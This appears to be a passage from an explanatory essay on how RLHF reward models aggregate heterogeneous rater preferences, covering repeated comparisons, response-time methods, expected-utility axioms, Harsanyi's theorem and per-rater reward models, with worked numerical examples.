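Aiyer and Shao study how many times one rater must repeat the same comparison before average utility can be recovered. They consider users who rank AI models on different tasks, and each combination of user and task is a context with its own utilities. They assume that choice noise is known and the same for everyone, and that repeated answers have independent errors.

They prove that the number of repetitions per context must grow in proportion to log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the method has to detect. They also give methods that need no more than this. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of repetitions instead of multiplying them. (The number of contexts still grows roughly with 1/gap².)

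To see how such a method works, let p be a rater's probability of picking option 1 and let q = 1 − p. With utility in units of choice noise, her difference in utility is

log(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The chance that a rater picks option 1 k times in a row is pᵏ, so developers can estimate each term from streaks. If her opening streak of s answers favours option 1, she contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s to the estimate, or the negative of that sum if it favours option 0. Averaging these contributions over raters estimates the series up to as many terms as there are repetitions.

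In the 70/30 example, the expected result changes as follows.

| Comparisons per rater | Expected estimate of option 1's average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.024 |
| 2 | +0.035 |
| 3 | +0.022 |
| 4 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −0.18 |

Four comparisons per rater are enough to get the sign of the estimate right. The estimate approaches the true value of −2.3 very slowly, because a rater who prefers an option by 10 units almost never chooses the other one.

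A more obvious method is to estimate each rater's utility by maximum likelihood, keep it within the allowed limits, and average the results. Aiyer and Shao show that this can require a number of repetitions proportional to 1/gap². An estimate for a rater at the limit can only err towards the middle, so the errors don't cancel in the average.

They also show that a method can use few comparisons on average by drawing a random number of repetitions for each context and giving rare long streaks more weight. In one simulation, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002. But some contexts still need many repetitions.

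No method can avoid the logarithm, because d comparisons per rater reveal only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that have the same values for all of these averages but average utilities of opposite sign. When d = 1, they are the same kind of pair as the united and divided populations.

Repeating comparisons helps less when preferences can be stronger. If no preference exceeds 1 unit, three comparisons per rater shrink the largest undetectable lead from 0.02 to about 0.0007. If preferences can reach 10 units, Aiyer and Shao's lower bound shrinks much more slowly, by little more than 1% per comparison in the long run. Repetition therefore helps least in populations like the 70/30 one, where single comparisons are most misleading.

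Current datasets contain far too few repeated comparisons by the same rater. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Each user cast fewer than three votes on average, and those votes may have involved different prompts or different pairs of models.

Collecting more votes might not help either, because people remember their answers. A rater who sees the same pair four times may repeat her first choice just to be consistent. The method would then treat a mild preference as a very strong one.

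### Response times

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a way to recover average utility when each anonymous rater labels only one pair. Developers would also have to record how long each rater took to choose, because people usually choose faster when they have a strong preference.

The method uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While a rater thinks, her evidence moves up and down at random but drifts towards the option she prefers. The drift rate v is her utility for option 1 minus her utility for option 0. She picks option 1 when the evidence reaches a threshold b, and option 0 when it reaches −b. If we ignore the time she takes, she picks option 1 with probability σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

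A rater's average decision time for a given pair is b × tanh(bv)/v, whichever option she picks. If b is ½ and we scale time so that an indifferent rater averages 10 seconds, the two populations give these results.

| | Average time when picking option 1 | Average time when picking option 0 |
|---|---|---|
| United population | 10.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Divided population | 9.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

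Choices of option 0 are much faster in the divided population because most come from the minority, who decide in 2 seconds on average. The choices are identical in the two populations, but the response times show that some raters in the divided population strongly prefer option 0.

To turn this into an estimate, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives each choice a weight that depends on t, the time it took. The weight is close to b/t − 1/b for very fast choices and close to zero for very slow ones. Choices of option 1 count as positive and choices of option 0 as negative. The average of these weighted choices equals the average difference in utility, no matter how raters disagree.

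Developers need the threshold to calculate the weights, but they don't know it. They can estimate it from the fastest responses, because how rare extremely quick decisions are depends mainly on the distance to the threshold and hardly at all on the drift. With linear utilities, the same approach recovers the average taste for each feature.

In simulations, and on a dataset of people choosing between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later, this method performed as well as one given the true threshold. A method that used only the choices stopped improving as the data grew, because its bias remained. These results support the theory for simple choices, but the experiments didn't include comparisons of AI responses.

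The method assumes that all raters share the same threshold, which amounts to assuming equal choice noise. A hasty rater has a low threshold and decides quickly even when she doesn't care much, so the estimate gives her too much weight. The paper suggests adjustments for unequal thresholds and for the time raters spend taking in the options before they start to decide.

The second adjustment would matter a lot for chatbot responses. Reading two long answers may take minutes, while choosing between them takes seconds, so differences in reading speed could easily hide differences in strength of preference. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers would have to collect new data to test whether the method works for reward models.

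## Do raters' labels express the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem adds up?

The examples so far have assigned each rater a utility for each response. Harsanyi's theorem needs vNM utilities, and a rater has those only if her preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Experiments suggest that many people violate at least one of these axioms. Even a rater whose preferences satisfied all four wouldn't reveal her vNM utilities through ordinary labels, because she doesn't compare lotteries when labeling.

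### Four demands on a rater

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, a rater either prefers one or is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. She may be unable to rank them, which isn't the same as indifference. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 in one country would make her prefer it. If she still can't rank them, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have such gaps.

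Labelling forms can't record a gap in a rater's preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no tie option, so raters had to favor one response. Chatbot Arena allows ties, but a tie could mean either a gap or indifference.

Transitivity requires that a rater who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Amos Tversky tested this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge.

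Tversky showed each pair of gambles 20 times to eight students. Between neighbouring gambles, most of them usually chose the larger prize, but between the first and the last they usually chose the better chance of winning. No utility function can produce this cycle. However, Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they showed this tendency in a first session. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) later argued that most such data are also consistent with people whose ranking is transitive at every moment but who switch between rankings.

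The independence axiom requires that adding the same third lottery to both options doesn't reverse a person's preference between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices that lead many people to break this axiom. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version of these choices with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
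| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |

The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of 2,400 is removed from both options. If we set the utility of winning nothing to zero, the majority's preference in the first choice requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u(2,500), and its preference in the second requires the opposite, so no vNM utilities fit both.

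The continuity axiom rules out infinitely strong preferences. If a rater prefers an excellent answer to a plain one and a plain one to a deadly one, the axiom requires her to give up the plain answer for a near-certain excellent one that carries some tiny risk of the deadly one. A rater who refuses however small the risk, and considers style only when two answers are equally safe, has no vNM utility. No experiment can prove that she breaks the axiom, because she might have accepted a smaller risk than any the researcher offered. If she does break it, a sum could represent her only by giving safety an infinite value, and her preferences would then decide every question that involved any risk.

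### What annotators' labels reveal

The participants in Tversky's and Kahneman's studies chose between sums of money, whereas annotators judge text, usually for pay and under written instructions. Lambert claims that essentially none of the vNM conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can become intransitive when responses are complex. These worries are plausible, but Lambert offers no measurements of annotators to support them.

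To test whether one rater's preferences are transitive, researchers need her judgments on every pair among three options, preferably several times each. Large datasets such as Chatbot Arena's rarely contain these judgments, because each user casts few votes.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found cycles in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. But the votes came from many users and many prompts, and pooling raters who are each consistent can produce cycles, so the votes don't show that any single user had intransitive preferences.

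Xing offers another explanation, which is that raters notice some differences more easily than others. In this model, the log odds of picking the first response are

η + β × (difference in value),

where value means what the rater would conclude after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how well she can see the difference on this pair, and η is a bias that has nothing to do with value, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets η to zero and keeps β the same for every pair.

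Suppose all raters value answers a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0. Answers b and c have the same layout, so raters can easily notice that c leaves out a step. Answer a has a different layout, which makes it hard to compare with either.

| Pair | Difference in value | β | First answer's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| a against c | 2 | 0.4 | 69.0% |
| b against c | 1 | 3 | 95.3% |

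Answer a beats both others, but its two win rates add up to only 128.9%, compared with 135.4% for b. So if raters compare all pairs equally often, the pooled reward model ranks b first, although every rater values a more than b. The earlier guarantee fails here: freely adjustable scores need not respect such unanimous preferences when the raters' attention varies between pairs.

Collecting more labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a win rate of 52.5% could come from a utility difference of 0.1 that raters see clearly (β = 1) or a difference of 10 that they barely notice (β = 0.01). Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and bias. Even when the size of the difference is known, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better is proportional to 1/β², so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

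Biases can also be undetectable in the data. If raters favour longer responses by a fixed amount per word, the reward model adds the same amount per word to each response's score and fits the labels perfectly. Order effects are easier to handle because developers can randomise which response comes first, but this doesn't remove them completely. If the true difference between two responses is 1 and coming first adds 1 to the log odds, the better response wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. A reward model fitted to the average of 69% would estimate the difference as only 0.80.

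Xing also studied a dataset in which people compared visual stimuli. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to real differences as others'. If raters of text vary as much, adding up their Bradley–Terry utilities could give a careful rater six times the influence of a careless one with the same values. Several methods for recovering average utility assume that raters don't differ in this way. Judging a visual stimulus is simpler than judging an essay, so the sixfold figure may not apply to text.

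### Choices without lotteries

Since raters never compare lotteries, their labels can't show whether they satisfy independence, and they don't measure vNM utility.

The difference between labels and utilities is clearest for a rater who never errs, because her labels reveal only her ranking. Pitis points out that any increasing function of a utility preserves the ranking, but only a linear one keeps it a vNM utility. Suppose Ann ranks x, y, z and Ben ranks z, y, x, and each gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. If both value y at 0.6, y has the highest sum, with 1.2 against 1 for x and 1 for z. If we square all the utilities, y's sum drops to 0.72 while the other two stay at 1, so y comes last. Ann and Ben would give the same labels in both cases.

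A rater who does err provides more numbers, but they come from how often her choice varies. The two scales coincide if her choices between lotteries follow the same rule as her choices between responses. For any lotteries L and M, this means

P(L over M) = σ(k × (expected utility of L − expected utility of M)),

with the same k for every pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this Boltzmann rationality. A definite response is a lottery with only one outcome, so the log odds between two responses are then k times the difference in their vNM utilities. The formula assumes that a rater maximises expected utility apart from random error, so labels that fit it on definite responses don't show that it holds for lotteries.

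Developers could test whether a rater's labels express her vNM utilities. Suppose she picks an excellent answer over a plain one 88% of the time, and a plain one over a harmful one 95% of the time. The log odds are about 2 and 3, so on a scale from 0 for harmful to 1 for excellent, the Bradley–Terry model puts the plain answer at 3/5. If that is also her vNM utility, she will be indifferent between getting the plain answer for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the excellent answer and a 40% chance of the harmful one. If she instead requires a 90% chance of the excellent answer, her vNM scale is different, and maximizing expected reward would mean taking risks that she rejects.

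Even if developers asked raters about lotteries, the utilities they inferred would depend on which lotteries they chose if raters violate independence. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, which implies that 3,000 is worth more than 0.8 times as much as 4,000. But when both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, which implies that 3,000 is worth less than 0.8 times as much. Developers would have to decide which answer to infer a rater's utilities from.

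### Is expected utility the right standard?

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the axioms describe how people ought to choose, not how they do. The theorem would then add up what raters would prefer after correcting their mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They suggest treating many biases as sensible shortcuts for people with limited time, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. But they deny that a rational person must satisfy the axioms.

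Their main target is completeness. The usual defence of this axiom is a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves someone with incomplete preferences worse off. Suppose a person prefers a job with a bonus to the same job without it, but can't rank either against a job in another city. She might swap the job with the bonus for the one in the other city, and then swap that for the job without the bonus, which she likes less than the one she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue for completeness and then for the other axioms.

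Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with an argument by Elliott Thornley. The person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap and doesn't require her to rank the two cities. But it makes her choice depend on past offers, which violates a principle Gustafsson's argument relies on, that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still ahead. Whether rationality requires completeness therefore depends largely on whether past offers may matter, which philosophers still dispute.

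Utilities can still be added when raters' preferences are incomplete, but the sum leaves some comparisons undecided. Suppose Ann's preference for x over y could reasonably count as anything from 2 to 6 units. If Ben prefers y by 1 unit, the sum favours x by 1 to 5, so x wins whichever number we choose for Ann. If Ben prefers y by 4, the sum lies anywhere from −2 to +2, so the winner depends on that number. A reward model gives definite scores in both cases, and in the second those scores settle a comparison that the raters' preferences leave open.

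Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to summing preferences, even complete ones. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The sum of their answers might track enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders' claims. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, adding up their judgments of harm will miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, or letting the people most exposed to a harm judge it. More generally, they want affected people to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system instead of having developers maximise a total.

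A utilitarian could accept much of this. In both examples the sum goes wrong because it leaves out somebody's interests or uses poorly informed answers, and a sum of everyone's informed preferences need not do either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule used in training from the standard by which we judge the result, so a utilitarian could support a veto because it leads to better totals. They also concede that some comparisons between people are easy, such as weighing one person's discomfort in a mask against another's severe illness. Negotiation can also fail, and for those cases they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting groups run separate systems where this harms nobody else.

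They also concede that in narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or checking homework, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single score can represent their preferences well enough. Their objection is therefore much stronger against using one reward for a general assistant that advises on careers and politics than against using one for summarising news articles.

### How near is nearly utilitarian?

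No real reward model will satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, but a defender could also argue that satisfying them approximately is enough. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* gives a precise version of this claim for the Pareto condition. Suppose that whenever every rater ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the aggregate scores the first at most ε below the second. Then some weighted sum of the raters' vNM utilities, with non-negative weights and a constant added, is within ε/2 of the aggregate on every lottery. The converse also holds, and with finitely many responses, the distance from the aggregate to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation of the Pareto condition.

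In the earlier example, identical raters value a harmful, a plain and an excellent answer at 0, 0.9 and 1, and their labels lead to fitted scores of −1.76, 0 and 1.76. The worst violation comes from a lottery with a 90% chance of the excellent answer and a 10% chance of the harmful one. Every rater is indifferent between this lottery and the plain answer, but the lottery's expected score is 1.41 higher. So ε is 1.41, or 40% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. This reward model isn't nearly utilitarian, since even the nearest weighted sum differs from its scores by 0.70 on some answers.

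Developers who check only pairs of single responses can also badly underestimate ε, because violations between lotteries can be much larger. In the construction by Ge and colleagues with six responses that varied in detail and warmth, the fitted score reversed a unanimous preference between single responses by only 0.02. The majority is indifferent between response b′ and a lottery with a 78% chance of a and a 22% chance of c, since both give it an expected utility of 3.9, and the minority prefers b′ by 0.66. But the lottery's expected score is 0.41, against 0.29 for b′. This violation of 0.12 is six times as large and more than a fifth of the range of scores. The nearest weighted sum is within about 0.06 of the fitted scores, but it gives the minority no weight.

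The theorem relaxes only the Pareto condition. It assumes that every rater has vNM utilities and that the aggregate maximises expected utility, so it does not cover Tversky's cycles, preferential gaps or the Allais choices. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* mentions a related result by McCarthy and colleagues (2020), in which an aggregate that violates both independence and the Pareto condition can still resemble a weighted sum for small changes. That result holds only if preferences vary smoothly, which rules out a rater who refuses all risk.

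### Agreement for opposite reasons

Differences in raters' beliefs cause a separate problem. Suppose a chatbot can recommend a herbal tea that makes people either sleepier or more alert. Ann values sleepiness at +10 and alertness at −12, and she thinks the tea has a 90% chance of making people sleepier. Ben's values are the reverse, and he thinks it has a 90% chance of making them more alert. If making no recommendation is worth 0 to both, each expects the tea to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8, so both label recommending it as better than making no recommendation.

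But whichever effect the tea has, either Ann or Ben gains 10 and the other loses 12, for a total of −2. An equally weighted sum therefore ranks the recommendation below saying nothing, whatever shared probability we use. A pooled reward model ranks the recommendation higher, in line with the unanimous labels. Most people would probably prefer the sum's ranking, since Ann and Ben agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the tea.

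Philippe Mongin showed that when both tastes and beliefs vary enough, an exact Pareto condition forces the aggregate to copy one person's tastes and one person's probabilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that developers can avoid this when tastes are similar. If everyone's utilities for outcomes are within ε/2 of one person's, developers can average the beliefs and still be approximately utilitarian. This result fits medical questions, where nearly all raters want the patient to recover and disagree mainly about which treatment works. It doesn't apply to Ann and Ben, who want opposite things.

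### Preferences, evidence or votes

Adding up raters' preferences also requires labels that express those preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that raters usually judge something narrower. A rater can correctly pick the response that follows the instructions better and still wish the model would give the other one.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that labels can play, and disagreement among raters means something different in each. Labels can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to check. They can be evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can be an exercise of authority, in which raters, as representatives of the public, help decide how the system should behave.

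| Role of the label | Likely reason for disagreement | What the reward should represent |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A rater misjudged what the designers want | The designers' judgment |
| Evidence about a fact | A rater is mistaken | The fact |
| Evidence about a community | The community is divided | The range of its views |
| Authority | Raters want different things | The outcome of a fair procedure |

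Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For such a project, a sum of the raters' utilities would be the wrong target even if developers could compute it. The usual assumption that disagreement is noise around a common truth fits their aim much better.

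The same is true when labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If some raters are more reliable than others, the best rule weights each vote by the log odds that the rater is right, so a rater who is right 90% of the time counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. This rule is a weighted sum, but it adds up opinions, and the weights measure reliability. A patient with a lot at stake gets no extra weight unless she knows more about the dose.

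A sum of utilities is a reasonable target in the other two roles, but neither requires it. Designers who use labels as evidence of what a community wants could decide to maximise its average utility, but the raters would not have made that decision. If raters have authority, a sum is one fair procedure among several. Coyne treats majority rule as the default for settling disagreements and thinks choosing between procedures requires further moral argument. He also requires that the group of raters be random or representative, and that developers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. A panel screened for agreement with the designers does not meet the first of these requirements.

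It isn't always clear which role raters are meant to play. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work under evidence, partly because Anthropic hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But Anthropic also let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which could equally mean it was giving them authority. Raters may be just as unsure of their role. When InstructGPT's instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater could have applied company policy, another her own taste and a third her guess about what most people think. Pooling their labels would combine answers to three different questions, and no choice of weights would make the result a sum of preferences.

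Coyne warns that a developer can use such confusion to avoid blame by selecting and training raters to agree with the company, then presenting the model as the public's choice. He recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own raters and method of combining their answers. For a medical chatbot, developers could ask doctors whether the dose is right and a representative group of patients which tone they prefer. Only the patients' answers would be candidates for a utilitarian sum.

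## Does adding up separate reward models for each rater give the sum?

If developers have labels that express what raters want, and know who gave each one, they can fit a separate reward model to each rater and add the models up instead of pooling the labels first. Shirali and colleagues suggest this as a practical alternative to discarding the labels on which raters disagree. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. But the weights depend on how noisy each rater is, which developers can't determine from comparisons alone.

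### Fit, average, relabel

Developers fit a separate reward function to the comparisons of each rater, or of each type of rater. They then average the rewards for each response, weighting each type by its share of the population, and train a policy on the average. Shirali and colleagues propose using the average to relabel a preference dataset, so that DPO or a similar method can train the policy without reinforcement learning. Developers should draw these labels at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the average reward, because always marking the response with the higher average as the winner would preserve only the ranking.

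In the 70/30 example, separate fits give option 1 a score of +1 for the majority and −10 for the minority. The weighted average is −2.3, which is the true value, so the trained policy favours option 0. In the summary example, medium-length summaries come last instead of first. Changing how often raters compare each pair makes some scores more precise than others, but with enough data it doesn't change the scores.

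A score of −10 is still hard to measure. A rater almost never picks the worse of two options that far apart, so developers can't learn the size of the gap by asking her to compare them. They have to infer it from smaller gaps, using intermediate responses or shared features.

### Twenty labels per person

Most datasets contain few labels from any one person. PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models, has about 19.5 comparisons per user, according to *EXACT* (2026). *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines persistent user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate responses.

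*EXACT* tests separate reward models for ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each, using a small adapter (a set of extra parameters) for each user. With three different base models, these predicted the preferred response 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *P-GenRM* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned reward model, listed separately from the personalised ones, reached about 63% on PRISM and 67–71% on Chatbot Arena. The two papers used different users and base models, so the gap may not be due to personalisation. But 20 labels are too few to fit a good reward model from scratch, and Halpern and colleagues call separate models infeasible with so little data per user.

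One solution is to group similar raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as a compromise between one model per person and one for everybody. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into clusters while learning a reward for each. It then relabels a shared pool of robot data with each reward and trains one policy per cluster. To get a single sum, developers would instead average the cluster rewards, weighted by cluster size. But each cluster's reward is still fitted to pooled ratings, so if low-income students end up in a cluster of mostly well-off ones, the fit still caps their influence.

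Another solution is to share features and give each person her own weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of reward functions from all users together. One function might track detail and another warmth. Each user's reward is a mixture of these functions, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and for a new user developers learn only the weights. The average reward is easy to compute, because it is the mixture with the users' average weights.

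In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar mixtures but also learn good starting weights. During training, they adjust the weights to fit some of a user's labels, test the result on her other labels, and change the starting point so that the next adjustment works better. They emphasize users whose labels the model predicts badly. Their experiments with Reddit summaries used 100 or 150 comparisons per training user and 50 per new user, well above the PRISM average. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea inside the network, where each user's changes to the parameters are the product of a shared matrix and an individual one.

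Sharing works only if the users are varied enough to reveal the features that matter. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that users' weights vary in every direction of the feature space. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) also makes success depend on the diversity of the observed population. If only a few raters hold a taste, it may get no feature of its own, and then it is missing from both their separate models and the sum.

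Developers can also infer a description of each rater from her labels. In variational preference learning (VPL), which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts to language models, one network turns several of a user's labelled pairs into a list of numbers, which the reward model uses to score responses. This can fail without obvious signs. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reverses all of a user's choices to simulate someone with the opposite tastes. In failed runs, the list hardly changes because the reward model has learned not to use it. The model then gives every rater the same scores, as a pooled reward model does, so averaging over raters changes nothing. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), which adapts its models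 with 60 comparisons per user, reports that VPL training broke down in two simulated robot environments.

Poor predictions for individuals matter less for a sum than for personalisation, because averaging over many raters cancels independent errors, though not systematic ones. Suppose a rater always picks the same option from a pair, and developers fit the gap g between the two scores with a penalty of g²/2. The fitted gap is 2.1 after 20 labels and 3.4 after 100, so a rater who labels five times as much gets almost 60% more influence. When Bose and colleagues learn the shared functions, they reduce this kind of imbalance by dividing each user's loss by her number of labels.

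### The free constant

Even a perfect model of each rater's choices doesn't determine that rater's exact scores. Adding 5 to all of Ann's scores changes none of her predicted choices, so we can't tell from her comparisons which version is right. The table gives Ann's and Ben's scores for two responses before and after such a change.

| | x | y | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's and Ben's scores | 0 and 4 | 2 and 1 | |
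| Sum | 4 | 3 | x |
| Lower score | 0 | 1 | y |
| Product | 0 | 2 | y |
| Scores with 5 added to Ann's | 5 and 4 | 7 and 1 | |
| Sum | 9 | 8 | x |
| Lower score | 4 | 1 | x |
| Product | 20 | 7 | x |

The sum is higher for x in both cases. The option that maximises the worst-off rater's reward, or the product of the rewards (Nash welfare), depends on an arbitrary constant.

Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues generalises this. Let f be a rule that turns the raters' scores for one response into a single score, and let s and t be the lists of their scores for two responses. The trained policy depends on the difference f(s) − f(t). If the policy must stay the same whatever constants c we add to the raters' scores, then

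f(s + c) − f(t + c) = f(s) − f(t).

Setting c to −t turns the left-hand side into f(s − t) − f(0). If we define ψ(v) as f(v) − f(0), this becomes

ψ(s) = ψ(t) + ψ(s − t).

So ψ of a sum of two lists is the sum of their ψ values, which is Cauchy's functional equation. If f is continuous or monotone, the equation's only solutions are linear, so f is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the raters' scores plus a constant.

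The formal statement of the proposition requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same, which is slightly too weak to guarantee an affine function. The exponential of the sum isn't affine, yet it ranks responses the same way whatever the constants. But adding constants stretches or shrinks the gaps between its scores, which changes the trained policy. Shirali and colleagues mention the stronger requirement of an unchanged policy when they introduce the result, and that requirement rules out the exponential.

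The proposition doesn't determine the weights or even show that they are positive. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. They also call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

There is a serious case for the excluded rules. Under a sum, a response that gives nine raters 1 unit each and takes 8 from a tenth counts as an improvement. Maximising the worst-off rater's reward would protect the tenth, and Park and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that applies this egalitarian principle to reward models. Nash welfare is a compromise between the sum and this rule. Doubling one rater's gain counts as much as doubling another's, so small gains to raters who have little can outweigh larger gains to raters who have a lot.

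Both rules need a common starting point for the raters' scores. If developers treat a refusal to answer as zero for everyone, they can use each rater's gain over a refusal, and the arbitrary constants cancel. Proposition 3.1 doesn't exclude this, because it covers only rules that use the scores of one response at a time. Borda count falls outside the proposition for the same reason, as Shirali and colleagues note. The worst-off rule still needs a common unit, but Nash welfare doesn't if the gains are positive, because multiplying all of Ann's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

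Choosing the starting point is a moral decision. A refusal may only annoy someone who wants a poem but could harm someone who has taken an overdose, and scoring both refusals as zero hides that difference.

### Choice noise sets the unit

Adding utilities across raters requires a common unit, though not a common zero point. Suppose rater A prefers x to y by 2 units of utility and rater B prefers y to x by 1.5, but A's choices are twice as noisy, so the same difference in utility affects them half as much. A Bradley–Terry fit recovers each rater's utility difference divided by that rater's choice noise. The sum of the two fitted reward models therefore favors y, even though the sum of the utilities favors x.

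| Rater | Utility lead of x | Choice noise | Chance of picking x | Fitted lead of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 2 | 73.1% | +1 |
| B | −1.5 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 |
| Sum | +0.5 | | | −0.5 |

The sum of utilities is higher for x, but the sum of fitted rewards is higher for y. More comparisons wouldn't help, because A would choose in exactly the same way if her lead and her noise were both 1.

Adding up separate reward models therefore gives each rater a weight of one divided by her noise. If each rater's noise is constant across comparisons and her Bradley–Terry utilities are her vNM utilities, this is a weighted sum in Harsanyi's sense. The weights are positive, so the sum respects unanimous preferences, and they don't depend on which pairs developers collect. But a rater who is tired or reading in a second language counts for less, even though she may care just as much. And if a rater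 judges medical answers more carefully than poems, her weight changes with the subject, so the sum fails the weights test.

Shirali and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all types of rater are equally noisy. Without that assumption, their argument about constants would also rule out the sum. Suppose we could multiply each rater's scores by any positive number without contradicting the data. If A prefers x and B prefers y, the sum could then rank either option first, depending on whose multiplier is large enough. The only weighted sums whose ranking never changes are those that give weight to just one rater.

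This resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who traced Arrow's result to the assumption that utilities are purely ordinal and incomparable between people. A utilitarian sum becomes possible once units of utility are comparable between people.

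Response times provide some of the missing information. With many timed choices from one rater, developers could estimate her decision threshold in the drift-diffusion model. If they have only one choice per person and wrongly assume that everyone shares a threshold, their estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the population. Even a correct threshold doesn't fully determine the unit, because the model assumes that everyone's evidence fluctuates equally while they think. If a rater's preferences, threshold and fluctuations were all twice as large, she would make the same choices at the same speed.

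The same paper shows that pooling can come close to averaging separate fits. In its experiment, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between sooner and later rewards, about 140 each. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits, one per participant. The pooled fit's list of tastes pointed within about 7° of this average, and the response-time method's within about 4°. But the choices involved only two features, and each separate fit was in units of that participant's noise, so the experiment doesn't show that either method came close to average utility.

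### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Sen and Weymark raised a similar problem when they objected to Harsanyi that vNM utility need not measure well-being. If Ann's well-being were the square root of her vNM utility, she would still make the same choices between lotteries, but adding her vNM utility to other people's would not give the sum of their well-being.

Even if Greaves is right that Harsanyi could define well-being by vNM utility, Ann's choices between lotteries show only how her own gains compare in size with each other. Someone still has to decide how they compare with Ben's. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Training doesn't require anyone to imagine being each rater, so by default the noise in each rater's choices determines how their gains compare with other raters'.

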